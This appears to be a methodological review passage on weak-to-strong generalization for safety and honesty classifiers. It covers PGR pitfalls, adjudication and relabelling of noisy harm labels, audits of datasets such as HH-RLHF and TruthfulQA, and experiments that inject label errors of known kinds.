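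Students sometimes score above the ceiling. The best method Le and colleagues tested exceeded it by 0.11 points on average when training and test data came from the same dataset. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Failure Trajectories* (2025), a student outperformed a ceiling model on ScienceWorld, a set of interactive science tasks.

A PGR above 100% does not necessarily mean something is wrong. Li and Cai show that weak labels can offset a bias in the student's training method. Suppose a penalty on large weights makes the student learn only half of any signal, and the true signal is 1. Trained on clean labels, the student learns 0.5, for a squared error of 0.25. A supervisor that exaggerates the signal to 1.6 has a squared error of 0.36, but a student trained on its labels learns 0.8, for a squared error of 0.04. Measured in squared error, PGR is 291%.

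Another comparison helps when the ceiling is doubtful. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) divides the error of a strong model trained on a limited set of clean labels by the error of the weakly trained student, counting only error above the unavoidable minimum. A ratio below 1 means that training on the clean labels directly would have worked better. Whether weak supervision beats the available clean labels is often the more practical question, and answering it does not require a ceiling.

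The other comparison is with the best score any model could achieve. Even a perfect model would lose points on examples where the label could go either way. *Bayes-Optimal BER and AUC* (2026) gives a way to estimate the lowest possible balanced error and the highest possible AUC from soft labels, such as the share of annotators who called a reply harmful, even when those labels are distorted. A ceiling far from this limit may reflect poor training or a missing concept. The estimate needs a lot of data, though. Part of its error bound falls only with the cube root of the number of examples, so halving that part takes eight times as many. The bound is also looser when one class is rare.

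### Ceilings below the supervisor

If the ceiling scores lower than the supervisor, the sign of PGR reverses and a bad student can appear excellent. Guo and Yang had this problem on ETHICS with a Mistral supervisor at 89.4% and a Llama 3 ceiling at 86.5%. The student got 66.9%, far below both, but these figures give a PGR of 776%. They rightly marked PGR as invalid for this pair and reported only the accuracies.

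In all four pairs of models that Guo and Yang tested, the plain student was less accurate than its supervisor on ETHICS, by 6 to 23 points. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, all four students were more accurate than their supervisors. PGR obscures this pattern. The ETHICS failure is too large and consistent to blame on a small denominator in PGR.

Guo and Yang then trained students only on examples where the supervisor gave the same answer when the order of the choices changed. Accuracy on ETHICS rose by 9 to 20 points in every pair. This suggests that unreliable weak labels caused much of the failure, although the remaining examples may also have been easier or have made the intended concept clearer.

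An inverted ceiling can mean that the "strong" model is not stronger at this task, that its training went badly, or that the supervisor shares more of the test labels' errors. Researchers can try better training settings and corrected labels. If the ceiling still does not beat the supervisor, they need another pair of models.

### An order for the checks

The cheapest checks come first.

1. **Report the basic figures.** Give the three accuracies, the number of test items and the share of each class.
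2. **Compare the ceiling with the supervisor.** If the ceiling is not clearly better, do not calculate PGR.
3. **Calculate an interval.** Use a paired bootstrap and several training runs. If the interval is too wide, add test items or report differences in percentage points.
4. **Change the metric.** Calculate PGR from balanced accuracy and AUC as well. If only the version based on accuracy is low, look at the cut-off, the class balance and class-dependent label errors.
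5. **Recheck the disputed labels.** Re-examine every test item on which the three models differ, without showing the judges the old label or the models' answers, and recalculate all the scores.
6. **Retrain the ceiling.** Use the best labels available and give the ceiling the same extra training as the student.
7. **Repeat the test on new data.** Use items that played no part in choosing the method, the cut-off or the training run. If PGR is still low, start looking for the cause in the training labels and in the student.

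## Relabelling and adjudicating safety data

If PGR is still low after the checks on the score, the next thing to check is the training labels. The most direct test is to have careful judges relabel some of the data and see whether recovery improves. The result is informative only if the new labels are better than the old ones, which is hard to guarantee with safety data. The new judges may disagree about harm as much as the first annotators did, or share their labelling habits.

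### A procedure for adjudication

1. Write the definition before anyone looks at the labels. It should settle the awkward cases, such as whether a reply that states a dangerous dose in order to prevent an accident counts as harmful.
2. Draw a random sample from the whole dataset and a separate sample of items where a model disagrees with the label. The random sample shows how common errors are, and the disagreements turn up many errors cheaply. Record each item's chance of selection.
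3. Shuffle the items and have at least two judges label each one independently. The judges should not see the old label, any model's answer or which sample the item came from.
4. Have the judges discuss the items on which they differ, or let another judge decide. Keep the labels from before the discussion.
5. Mark every item as correct, error, real disagreement or undecidable. An old label is an error if the judges agree that it is wrong under the written definition. A real disagreement remains when judges understand the item and the definition in the same way and still differ. An item is undecidable if it lacks the necessary information, such as an earlier part of the conversation.

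Label quality depends heavily on who the judges are. Two members of Nahum and colleagues' team judged 222 disputed items, agreeing on 75.7% before discussion and 93.2% afterwards. Their kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.49 to 0.85. Crowd workers with little screening had a kappa of only 0.07, so adding more of them would have been a slow way to get good labels. The rise after discussion doesn't prove that the labels became more accurate, since one judge may have given way to the other.

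Judges can agree perfectly and still be wrong. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), a study of false answers from language models, had two raters mark replies as correct, incorrect or abstained. Replies that only asked the user for more information counted as abstaining, but both raters marked all 19 such replies in their shared sample as incorrect. A later review of 468 replies changed 247 labels. Mixing in some items whose correct label follows directly from the written definition can help reveal such shared errors.

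Separate marks prevent an audit from counting every dispute as an error. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (2026) reports an audit of 606 claims that an automatic checker had rejected. Of these, 284 contradicted the guidelines. The checker was wrong about 235, another 50 were correct according to a different source, and 37 followed a different version of the guidelines. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) recommends keeping unanswerable questions with the label "N/A" to test whether a model identifies them as unanswerable. For a PGR calculation, though, researchers should exclude undecidable items for all three models and report how many there were.

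Real disagreement is harder to recognise, because a judge may also be inconsistent. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) finds that, in two datasets of human preferences on safety-related and ordinary questions, the typical annotator often treats similar prompts differently. Asking the same judges again a few weeks later, with some items slightly reworded, helps to distinguish disagreement from inconsistency. If two judges give different answers and each repeats their own, they probably really disagree, while a judge who switches may have been careless or unsure.

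Some disagreement is normal even with good labels. In *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), people without AI tools re-annotated preference pairs that already had human-verified labels, and reproduced 81% of the labels on uncontroversial pairs and 76% on potentially controversial ones. So if an audit disputes a fifth of the labels in a subjective dataset, the annotation is not necessarily unusually bad.

### What a review of disagreements misses

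A model's disagreements help locate label errors but are a poor basis for estimating how many there are. Suppose a model disagrees with 1,000 of a dataset's 10,000 harm labels. Judges re-examine all 1,000 and find 400 wrong. They also check a random 300 of the 9,000 labels that the model agrees with and find 15 wrong. That 5% error rate suggests about 450 errors among the agreements.

| Estimate | Calculation | Error rate |
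|---|---|---|
| Errors as a share of the disagreements | 400 / 1,000 | 40% |
| Errors among disagreements as a share of the dataset | 400 / 10,000 | 4% |
| All errors found as a share of all items checked | 415 / 1,300 | 32% |
| Weighted estimate | (400 + 450) / 10,000 | 8.5% |

Only the weighted estimate is right, and with 300 agreements checked, its 95% interval is about 7% to 11%. More than half of the estimated errors are in labels that the model agreed with. These errors are especially important here because a student may well imitate an error that one model shares with the annotators.

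Weights also matter when auditing cases where labels agree. In *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (2026), reviewers checked 90 of 1,400 cybersecurity benchmark tasks on which earlier labels had agreed, oversampling the suspicious categories. They found two errors, or 2.2%. Both were in a category of 149 tasks from which they had drawn 25, so the weighted rate was only 0.85%. Weighting can also change the apparent balance between types of error. The audits of a model's labels for remote jobs on LinkedIn in *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) found 73 missed cases and 14 false positives, a ratio of about five to one, but the weighted ratio was 21 to one.

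When reviewers find no errors, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the error rate is roughly three divided by the number of items checked. In *RealCompanion* (2026), reviewers read 119 items that had passed an automatic audit and found no faulty labels, so the rate of missed errors could still be as high as about 2.5%.

Rechecking only the test items on which the three models disagree is enough to correct a PGR, but not to estimate an error rate or clean training labels.

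### An algorithmic audit of eleven safety datasets

*Unmasking and Improving Data Credibility* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) contains one of the best-known estimates of label errors in safety data. The researchers built eleven datasets from five sources. Seven used different labels for the same online comments, from the Civil Comments collection, and the other four contained conversations with chatbots.

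Their method needs no training and no labels known to be correct. A small language model first turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar content close together. The algorithm counts how often a text has the same label as its two nearest neighbours and uses these counts to estimate the rate of label errors in each class. It then flags the labels that differ most suspiciously from those of the surrounding texts, up to the estimated number of errors, and replaces them.

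The algorithm flagged 6.16% of labels on average. The rates were 15.11% for Anthropic Harmless, 12.36% for Anthropic Red-Team, 6.96% for BeaverTails, 4.46% for SafeRLHF, and between 2.22% and 5.74% for the Civil Comments labels. People did not fully check these figures.

In a partial check of the toxicity labels in Civil Comments, annotators reviewed 1,000 comments that the algorithm had flagged. They agreed with the algorithm on 415 and preferred the original label on the other 585, so by their judgement, automatic replacement would have broken more labels than it fixed. They also found 189 errors in a random sample of 1,000 comments that the algorithm had not flagged.

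Zhu and colleagues divide 415 by the total of 604 errors and conclude that the algorithm detected 68.7% of them. But they checked equal numbers of flagged and unflagged comments, and flagged comments make up only 4.82% of the dataset. With the right weights, the error rate is

0.0482 × 0.415 + 0.9518 × 0.189 = 0.20

or about 20%, and the algorithm found only about a tenth of the errors. Some of that 20% is probably real disagreement. The dataset counted a comment as toxic if at least about 30% of its original annotators had called it toxic, so many labels came from a split vote.

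*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) reports a lower rate of undetected errors. Reviewers found only 11 errors in 5,000 conversations that an automatic check had passed. The two studies differ so much that nobody should assume an error rate for unflagged labels without checking a sample.

The high rate for Anthropic Harmless comes from how Zhu and colleagues converted its labels. The original annotators saw two conversations and chose the less harmful one. Zhu and colleagues split each pair and labelled the chosen conversation "harmless" and the other "harmful". If both were harmful, the chosen one got the wrong label, although the annotator had made no mistake. They name this as the main source of noise in the dataset. In Red-Team, they gave every exchange the label of the whole conversation, so an innocent opening question could be labelled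 "harmful". A weak-to-strong study that converts its data in the same way would create the same errors.

### When a low-salience concept looks like noise

The algorithm assumes that a text and its nearest neighbours have the same true label. This works if the embedding places harmful and harmless texts in different regions. If the embedding mainly reflects subject matter, the algorithm can mistake correct labels for errors.

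The nearest neighbours of the harmless reply to the parent who asked about painkillers are likely to be other replies about overdoses. If most of these are harmful and correctly labelled, the algorithm may treat this reply's correct "harmless" label as an error and change it to "harmful". Repeated across the dataset, such changes make the labels follow the subject more closely. A student that has learned only to recognise dangerous subjects will then score better on the "cleaned" test, and the researchers may conclude that noisy labels were the problem.

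The estimated error rate has the same problem. For Anthropic Harmless, the algorithm estimated that about half the examples in each class were mislabelled. Uninformative labels would produce this result, but so would informative labels if the embedding did not capture how harmful a conversation was.

*Noise-Aware Generalization* (2025) tested a method that treats hard-to-fit examples as probable label errors. On image data from several sources, the method took most of its "clean" examples from one source and treated most examples from another as noise. Relabelling then added errors. Safety data often have the same structure, with some harms much rarer or subtler than others.

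Better algorithms reduce the number of mistakes without removing this ambiguity. *Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) presents a newer method that improved on the tool of Zhu and colleagues by a relative 19% on average. That is useful for cleaning a dataset, but diagnosing low salience requires a method that doesn't depend on the concept already being salient. People therefore need to check a sample of the changed labels, including some where the subject and the intended concept suggest different labels.

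### Strong models as relabellers

Having a language model read each text and apply a written definition avoids the assumption about neighbours. Nahum and colleagues estimate that this is 100 to 1,000 times cheaper than human annotation. When their combined models were more than 95% confident that a label was wrong, experts agreed over two thirds of the time.

Relabelling is still circular if the relabelling model resembles the student. Both may find "dangerous subject" more salient than "harmful", in which case the student's mistakes would be marked correct under the new test labels. PGR would then rise even if the student were no better at judging harm.

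A relabeller trained on the old labels is even worse, because it may repeat their errors. *Stop Replacing Noise with Noise* (2026) examines labels that a model produced while training on noisy data. In the region where the data looked cleanest, only 74.7% of the model's labels were correct, and the model repeated 99.7% of the wrong original labels.

Researchers sometimes treat model-corrected labels as ground truth. *RLTHF* (2025) trained a reward model on the human preferences in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, then reversed the 25% of preferences that the model disagreed with and used the result as ground truth in all its experiments. Training on the relabelled data gave better results than training on the original data. This suggests that many of the changes were useful, but it does not show that the remaining labels were right, and a preference that was hard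 for the model to learn would have looked like an error.

A model and a dataset may also disagree because they use different thresholds. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), Claude Haiku labelled 22.3% of about 1.25 million Civil Comments as toxic. Its reported hit and false-alarm rates imply that only about 8% were toxic according to the reference labels. The two sets of labels differ on 20% of comments, mostly because Haiku applied a stricter standard, so counting every difference as a label error would overstate the error rate.

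Using several models helps if their errors differ. For *Safety-Flag* (2026), models from OpenAI and Anthropic relabelled 150 items under a written policy without seeing the existing labels. This guards against the quirks of one company's model, though not against a feature that is salient to both models. The pipeline in *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) is more exposed to shared errors. It accepted 20,133 labels on which three models agreed and sent only the disputed items to people, so nobody would have reviewed a mistake that all three models made.

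Four precautions make model-based relabelling safer for this purpose:

- Let the model choose items for people to review, and leave the final label to the people.
- Do not use the weak supervisor, the student, the ceiling or any model trained on the dataset's labels as the relabeller.
- Have people check a random sample of the labels that the model leaves unchanged.
- Test the relabeller on pairs with the same subject but different answers, such as a dose given to a worried parent and the same dose given to someone planning a poisoning. If it gives both replies the same label, its labels cannot show whether the student has learned harm or only the subject.

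### Audits of harm and honesty benchmarks

The largest human audit of HH-RLHF confirms that its labels are often unsuitable for a yes-or-no test of harm. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) examined a random sample of 4,200 conversations that annotators had chosen as the less harmful of two. They judged 43.7% harmful. In another 44.5%, the model avoided harm only by failing, for example by replying with nonsense. The remaining 11.8% were acceptable refusals or explanations.

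These figures do not measure the original annotators' error rate, because the annotators were asked only to choose the less harmful conversation and were given no definition of harm. An annotator who prefers a nonsensical reply to a recipe for poison has followed the instructions. But a student trained on such choices may well learn "unhelpful" as well as "harmless", and its low score on a test of harm would then reflect the choice of labels.

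Mismatch rates from audits of safety-classifier data also need careful reading. In *Paved with True Intents*, Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues (2026) had people relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a dataset for training such classifiers. The new labels matched the old ones for 72% of prompts. The team had picked prompts that were difficult for a classifier, with a predicted chance of harm between 35% and 65%, so the 28% mismatch is not an estimate for the whole dataset. Their annotators' kappa was only 0.55, so part of the mismatch is probably real disagreement. The team used a four-point scale that separated "uncertain" from "completely" safe or harmful, which preserves more of this information than a yes-or-no label.

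*CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models debate whether a reply breaks a written policy, and reports that it uncovered some label noise in existing benchmarks. The system judges by the policy it is given, so a label it disputes may still be correct under the original annotators' definition. For *ATBench* (2026), a benchmark of unsafe behaviour by AI agents, five human reviewers checked every item. They changed only 5 safe-or-unsafe verdicts but corrected 165 finer labels, such as the source of the risk. They revised a label only when the evidence did not support it, so doubtful verdicts tended to stay unchanged.

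TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, is the most thoroughly audited honesty benchmark. *When Benchmarks Age* (Jiang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the correct answer could change over time for 19.58% of its 817 questions, and that 36.88% of the reference answers to those questions were out of date by July 2025. That is about 59 questions, or 7% of the benchmark. The estimate comes from an automatic search whose answers were right about 90% of the time in a human check, so some of the 59 reference answers may still be correct.

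Better-informed models lose more marks from these outdated answers. On 23.13% of the time-sensitive questions, GPT-4o mini gave a current answer that the benchmark marked wrong, compared with 8.13% for Llama 3 8B. This would lower GPT-4o mini's score on the whole benchmark by about 4.5 points and Llama's by about 1.6. In a weak-to-strong experiment, the same effect could make a student look worse than it is.

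TruthfulQA has another fault that relabelling cannot fix, which is that correct answers can often be identified without the question. In *Gaming TruthfulQA*, TurnTrout (2025) showed that simple rules could in theory reach 79.6% on the original multiple-choice version this way. The benchmark's creators responded with a two-choice version. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) then trained a simple classifier on six surface features of the new version's answers, including their length and the number of negative words, and it picked out correct answers with 68.9% accuracy. Negation was the most useful clue, since the truthful reply to a myth is often "no".

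Even if every label in such a test is right, the model may still learn a competing feature, so adjudicators should also check how well surface features predict their labels. Namjoo and colleagues removed the pairs that most strengthened the pattern and kept 476 of 790. On those 476 pairs, the classifier's AUC was 0.528, close to the 0.5 of random guessing.

### Comparing original and adjudicated labels

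Researchers can train on either the original or the adjudicated labels and test on either, which gives four combinations. The experiment works best if both sets of labels cover the same inputs and undecidable items are removed from every combination.

For the adjudicated training runs, the researchers retrain the weak supervisor on the new reference labels, have it relabel the student's data, and retrain the student. They also retrain the ceiling model, then score all the models against both versions of the test. The table gives four hypothetical patterns of PGR.

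| Original training, original test | Original training, adjudicated test | Adjudicated training, original test | Adjudicated training, adjudicated test | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | The errors that the judges corrected are not the cause. The concept may be absent or have low salience. |
| 20% | 60% | 20% | 60% | The test labels were wrong, and the student had already learned the concept. |
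| 20% | 20% | 55% | 60% | Errors in the training labels held the student back, and the original test was fairly sound. |
| 20% | 25% | 25% | 60% | Training and test labels share a fault. Better training helps, but the original test hides the gain. |

The last pattern is likely when the same annotators labelled both sets. A researcher who corrected only one set would see little improvement and might wrongly rule out label errors as the cause.

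PGR alone can mislead, because better training labels also improve the supervisor and the ceiling. Suppose the supervisor, student and ceiling score 70%, 74% and 90% before adjudication, and 78%, 80.8% and 92% afterwards. PGR is 20% both times, although the student has gained 6.8 points. The ceiling's accuracy also helps to reveal different definitions: if it is high whenever the training and test labels come from the same set and low whenever they don't, each set is probably internally consistent but follows its own definition.

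Few projects have the resources to adjudicate all their training data. A smaller adjudicated set is enough if the comparison uses the same inputs with their original labels, which keeps the amount of data constant. Repeating the adjudication and comparison on a matched capability task also helps.

Nahum and colleagues used nearly the same design, but without a weak supervisor. They had language models flag suspicious training labels, removed or reversed them, and retrained classifiers. Performance on the adjudicated test labels rose by up to 4%, while the same changes to randomly chosen training labels gave no such gain. They did not report the retrained classifiers' performance on the original test labels, so one of the four combinations of training and test labels is missing.

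They also scored models without the extra training changes on both versions of the test. GPT-4's AUC rose from 0.81 on the original labels to 0.93 on the adjudicated ones, while a classifier trained on the original data fell from 0.84 to 0.80 and dropped from second place to eighth out of nine. We would expect this if the classifier had learned the annotators' errors. However, experts reviewed only the labels that differed from the answers of a group of models including GPT-4, so every correction moved the test towards that group's answers. Two models outside the group also gained 12%, so this selection is less likely to explain the whole effect, but both were closely related to GPT-4.

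Zhu and colleagues changed both the training and test labels, then also tested on only the items whose labels the algorithm had not changed. The table shows the percentage accuracy of BERT, a small language model.

| Dataset | Original training and test | Cleaned training and test | Original training, unchanged test items | Cleaned training, unchanged test items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 88.44 | 92.14 | 91.64 | 92.05 |
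| SafeRLHF | 86.04 | 91.38 | 90.22 | 91.28 |
| Red-Team | 79.26 | 82.13 | 82.12 | 82.88 |
| Harmless | 49.72 | 68.81 | 48.01 | 63.16 |

On BeaverTails, cleaning both the training and test sets appears to add 3.7 points, but cleaning the training data adds only 0.4 points on test items whose labels did not change. Most of the apparent gain therefore comes from changing the test set. Harmless is the exception, with a gain of 15 points on unchanged items. In that dataset, the algorithm replaced labels that BERT could not predict at all with labels based on similar texts, which are easier for a language model to learn whether or not they are correct. Testing on unchanged items cannot show whether the new labels are correct, because it leaves out every item whose label changed.

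## Training on label errors of known size and kind

Adjudication removes errors from a safety dataset, but it usually leaves some doubt about whether the new labels are right. Researchers can also start with a task whose labels are almost certainly correct, such as checking arithmetic, deliberately corrupt some of them, and measure how far PGR falls. If errors like those in the safety data lower PGR on arithmetic to its level on the safety task, label errors are enough to explain the low safety score. If PGR hardly changes, something else is probably limiting the student's performance.

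The kind of error matters at least as much as the number. Li and Cai showed theoretically that a student inherits only the errors it can represent. Burns and colleagues had already tested a similar idea experimentally.

### Errors that a student can copy

Their first test used linear probes and SciQ, a set of science questions. The team took activations from a medium-sized model in the GPT-4 family and trained each weak supervisor on only the first k numbers of each activation. The student was a probe that used all the numbers, so it could reproduce any supervisor exactly. The supervisors trained on 10,000 examples and labelled another 13,000 for the student.

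The students were not much more accurate than their supervisors, and they agreed with them considerably more often than the supervisors were right. The team then replaced the supervisors' labels with reference labels, flipping enough of them at random to match the supervisors' accuracy. Students trained on these labels became much more accurate than the labels themselves. The task, activations and label accuracy were the same in both cases, so the difference must come from which labels were wrong. Errors that a student can learn to imitate can therefore keep PGR low even when the student is capable of doing better.

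If a share e of yes-or-no labels is flipped at random, the signal shrinks to 1 − 2e times its original size, and the student needs roughly 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many labels to average out the errors. That is about 1.6 times as many at an error rate of 10%, 2.8 times at 20% and 25 times at 40%.

In a third test, the team combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a supervisor that used 300 features. The student was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips, which suggests that it learned the imitable errors but not the random ones.

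This result means a respectable PGR can be misleading. Suppose a supervisor is 80% accurate and the ceiling is 90%. Flipping a random sixth of its labels reduces their accuracy to 70%. A student that only averages out the flips gets back to 80%, so its PGR is 50% when measured from the noisy labels but zero when measured from the original supervisor. The same could happen with human labels if a student corrects annotators' random mistakes but keeps their shared prejudices.

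### Six error patterns with equal accuracy

Burns and colleagues next made six sets of weak labels for each of several language tasks, all with the same error rate as a real weak model. The last column of the table lists what each error pattern might correspond to in safety data. This interpretation is not part of their study.

| Labels that were wrong | Possible counterpart in safety data |
|---|---|
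| Those a real weak model got wrong | Replies too difficult for the annotator |
| A random selection | Slips of attention |
| Those on the longest inputs | Annotators skimming long conversations |
| Those on the shortest inputs | Replies with too little context to judge |
| Those on which the strong ceiling was least confident | Close calls |
| Those on which the strong ceiling was most confidently correct | Clear cases that a bad rule gets backwards |

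PGR varied widely between these patterns, even on the same dataset. It was generally higher when the errors were harder for the student to imitate, and random errors were among the easiest to overcome. An error rate alone, such as 15%, is therefore a poor guide to how much PGR should fall.

### Putting the weak label in the prompt

In the most extreme test, the researchers added the supervisor's verdict to every prompt, as "I think this is correct. What do you think?" or "I think this is incorrect. What do you think?" The student could then match its training labels perfectly just by repeating the verdict.

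| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the weak label in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on weak labels | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence objective | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The confidence objective still achieved some recovery on several tasks. On average, though, nearly all of its advantage disappeared.

The weak labels were no worse than before, but the supervisor's answer became an obvious feature of the input. The test therefore made a competing feature more salient as well as making errors easy to copy. The collapse still depended on errors in the labels, because copying a perfect supervisor would do no harm.

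The researchers also tried to make imitation harder by adding random noise to ordinary weak labels. The students matched the weak labels less closely, especially early in training, but their final performance did not improve.

### Agreement with the supervisor's mistakes

Two diagnostics help show whether something similar is happening on a real safety task. The simpler one measures how often the student agrees with its supervisor on test items the supervisor got wrong. Students with the same PGR can differ a lot on this measure. In the invented example below, the supervisor is right on 700 of 1,000 items and both students have a PGR of 20%.

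| | Right where the supervisor is right (of 700) | Right where the supervisor is wrong (of 300) | Accuracy | Agreement on the supervisor's mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student A | 690 | 40 | 73% | 87% |
| Student B | 580 | 150 | 73% | 50% |
| Strong ceiling | 670 | 180 | 85% | 40% |

Student A has probably copied its supervisor. Student B corrects half of the supervisor's mistakes but adds 120 of its own, which suggests a different problem, such as a competing feature that the supervisor doesn't use or training that went badly.

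In the 2023 experiments, students trained in the ordinary way resembled Student A. On language tasks, chess and reward modelling, their agreement with the supervisor was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. The confidence objective reduced agreement mainly by making students copy fewer mistakes. In a few cases, the student agreed with the reference labels more often than with the weak labels it had trained on.

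Some agreement is normal because the same items are hard for different models, so the table includes the ceiling. A student trained on random flips is another useful baseline. It was not trained on the supervisor's mistakes, so if it makes them anyway, the two models probably share a tendency, such as reacting to a dangerous subject. The reference labels on these items also need checking, because if the supervisor and the student are both right and the reference label is wrong, the diagnostic counts a shared correct answer as a copied mistake.

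Confidence scores allow a finer distinction between errors. In *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, Osooli, Batool and colleagues (2026) trained models on PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, two datasets of human preferences about helpful and harmless replies. They scored each model's preference for the better reply from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means undecided. They then measured the share of the strong model's errors that were confident and occurred on items where the weak model scored close to 0.5. They call this "blind-spot deception", although it measures confident error, not intent to deceive.

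The strong model probably did not simply copy an error of this kind, since the weak model's prediction on that item was uncertain. It may have extended a pattern from other examples or picked up a competing feature. Osooli and colleagues found that these errors were most strongly associated with how widely the strong model's scores varied. They did not inject any label errors, so this association cannot establish what caused the strong model's errors.

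### Accuracy that rises and then falls

The other diagnostic is to measure the student's accuracy on reference labels at regular intervals during training. Burns and colleagues saw this accuracy rise and then fall on reward modelling, and the same happened on their language tasks. When the label errors were on the longest inputs, a pattern that is very easy to learn, accuracy began to fall much sooner. When the errors were random, accuracy often improved throughout training.

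Using the reference labels to pick the student's best checkpoint (saved version) produced the gains of about 5 points of PGR on reward modelling and 15 on the language tasks. On the language tasks, this was also about 10 points better than stopping when agreement with held-out weak labels was highest. Stopping by weak labels is more realistic, because a developer who has only those labels can't identify the best checkpoint. When the gap between supervisor and student was large, the confidence objective cut the advantage of stopping by reference labels instead of weak ones from about 15 points to about 5.

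These gains are slightly too large, because the best of many noisy measurements is partly due to chance. Researchers can avoid this by choosing the checkpoint on one set of reference labels and scoring it on another. They should also plot the same curve for the ceiling. If the ceiling's accuracy also falls, the problem may be the training settings rather than the weak labels.

Labels can be harmful even when the curve never falls. In *NoiseBench*, Merdjanovska, Aynetdinov and Akbik (2024) trained models to find the names of people, organisations and places in text. The models learned the correct patterns before they began to fit simulated errors, but they fitted real errors from the start. Choosing the epoch (pass through the data) with the best score on clean test labels raised the average result across the datasets only from 77.2 to 77.8. A student that learns annotators' habits this early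 would have no good checkpoint to return to, which is compatible with the small gain on reward modelling.

### Why random flips understate human error

The same study shows that simulated label errors can do much less damage than real ones. The original expert labels were wrong for about 5.5% of the names, and training on them reduced the score from 94.0 to 89.8. Merdjanovska and colleagues then simulated errors at a rate of 5.9%, copying how often the experts had confused each class with each other class. Training on the simulated errors reduced the score only to 93.7.

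Real mistakes are more plausible than simulated ones. A person might label "Swiss" as a place, while the simulation labeled "Grand Prix" as one. Across six sources of real errors, models scored 2.5 points lower on average than with the simulated equivalents. The one exception was a set of labels from automatic rules and other models, where the simulated errors lowered scores more.

*Robust Testing for Deep Learning using Human Label Noise* (2024) found a similar pattern when it compared human and synthetic errors in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. More of the human errors were wrong labels that a model would predict even without training on the mislabelled photograph. For example, people had labelled a group of similar deer as horses. In *AlleNoise* (2024), a text-classification dataset with real errors, models also memorised more of the real errors than of the synthetic ones.

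Copying the rate of confusion between classes is even less adequate when the only classes are "harmful" and "harmless", because it amounts to flipping a random share of the labels in each class. This would spread false alarms evenly over harmless replies about cooking, tax and painkillers, even if annotators had made nearly all of theirs on replies about painkillers. Random flips are still useful as a control, because they show the effect of the same number of errors without a pattern.

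### Controlled errors in preference and safety data

Several recent studies have added errors to the kind of data that developers use for safety training. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, reversed between 0% and 50% of the preferences in HH-RLHF and trained two reward models, one with 86 million parameters and one with 2 billion. Reversing 10% at random reduced the smaller model's accuracy by only 0.9 points. Accuracy was above 61% when 30% were reversed and fell to chance when half were reversed.

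The reward margin, the average difference between a model's scores for the preferred and the rejected reply, was much more sensitive to label errors. It halved in the smaller model when about 16% of preferences were reversed, and in the larger one at about 33%. In the smaller model, the correlation between a reply's length and its score also rose, from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.29 with 30% reversed. Random errors can therefore make a competing feature such as length more influential by weakening the signal for the intended concept, even though they do not favour that feature.

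Wu also reversed 30% of preferences, chosen by margin. Reversing the pairs with the smallest margins nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing those with the largest margins left most of it intact. If human errors are concentrated on pairs with small margins, random reversals would again understate the harm. The result needs replication, since it is not obvious why reversing the pairs with the largest margins should have so little effect.

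HH-RLHF is a poor starting point for measuring the full effect of errors, because even the 0% condition contains many disputed labels. In a separate experiment by Wu, 50 participants agreed with the existing labels only 56.1% of the time. The models also learned directly from human preferences, without a weak supervisor, so their results cannot be converted into PGR.

*Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) reports that safety judgements survive considerable random label noise. Its reward models were trained on graded preferences, such as "slightly better" or "much better". Their average score on the reward-model test RewardBench was 0.804 with 25% of training labels randomised, 0.757 with 50% and 0.722 with 75%. Safety scores stayed between 0.743 and 0.895 in every condition except complete randomisation. Shifting the grades systematically also made little difference. These results count against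 the idea that safety preferences are unusually fragile, but the study did not test errors tied to a reply's subject or other features.

Noise levels from different studies are easy to misread because some studies randomise labels and others flip them. Randomising half of the labels in a yes-or-no task leaves 75% of them correct, because half of the random labels are right by chance. Flipping half of them leaves no information. Wu flipped labels, so the 50% condition there is far more severe than 50% randomisation.

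The training objective also affects how much harm errors do. Yao, Xu and colleagues' *On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) corrupted up to half of the weak labels and compared several ways to penalise a student for departing from them. An objective based on Hellinger distance, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are, performed best with 10% to 40% noise. Two others did better than the standard objective at 50% noise. A comparison between a safety task and a clean one should therefore use the same objective for both.

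### Copying a safety dataset's errors onto a clean task

An experiment is more informative if it reproduces the pattern of label errors as well as their number. This requires an audit of the safety data that weights its samples properly and records which kinds of items were mislabelled.

1. Choose a task with near-certain labels, and use the same supervisor, student and training method as on the safety task. Train without added errors first. If recovery is already as low as on the safety task, the clean task cannot show what the errors do.
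2. Describe the audited errors by their features. The audit might show, for example, that annotators marked 40% of harmless replies about dangerous subjects as harmful, but only 2% of other harmless replies.
3. Find a feature of the clean task to stand in for the dangerous subject. In arithmetic, it could be the presence of a fraction. It should be about as common, as closely related to the right answer and as easy for the student to detect as the dangerous subject is in the safety data.
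4. Inject the errors at the same rates. Here, that means marking 40% of correct solutions with fractions as incorrect, and 2% of other correct solutions.
5. Make a control version with the same number of errors in each class but in random places.
6. Put the errors where they occurred in the safety study. Mistakes by human annotators belong in the reference labels that train the supervisor, which then labels the student's data as usual.
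7. Test every student on clean labels to see what it learned. To find out whether the errors could also reproduce the published PGR, repeat the calculation with the same kind of errors in the test labels and in the ceiling's training data.

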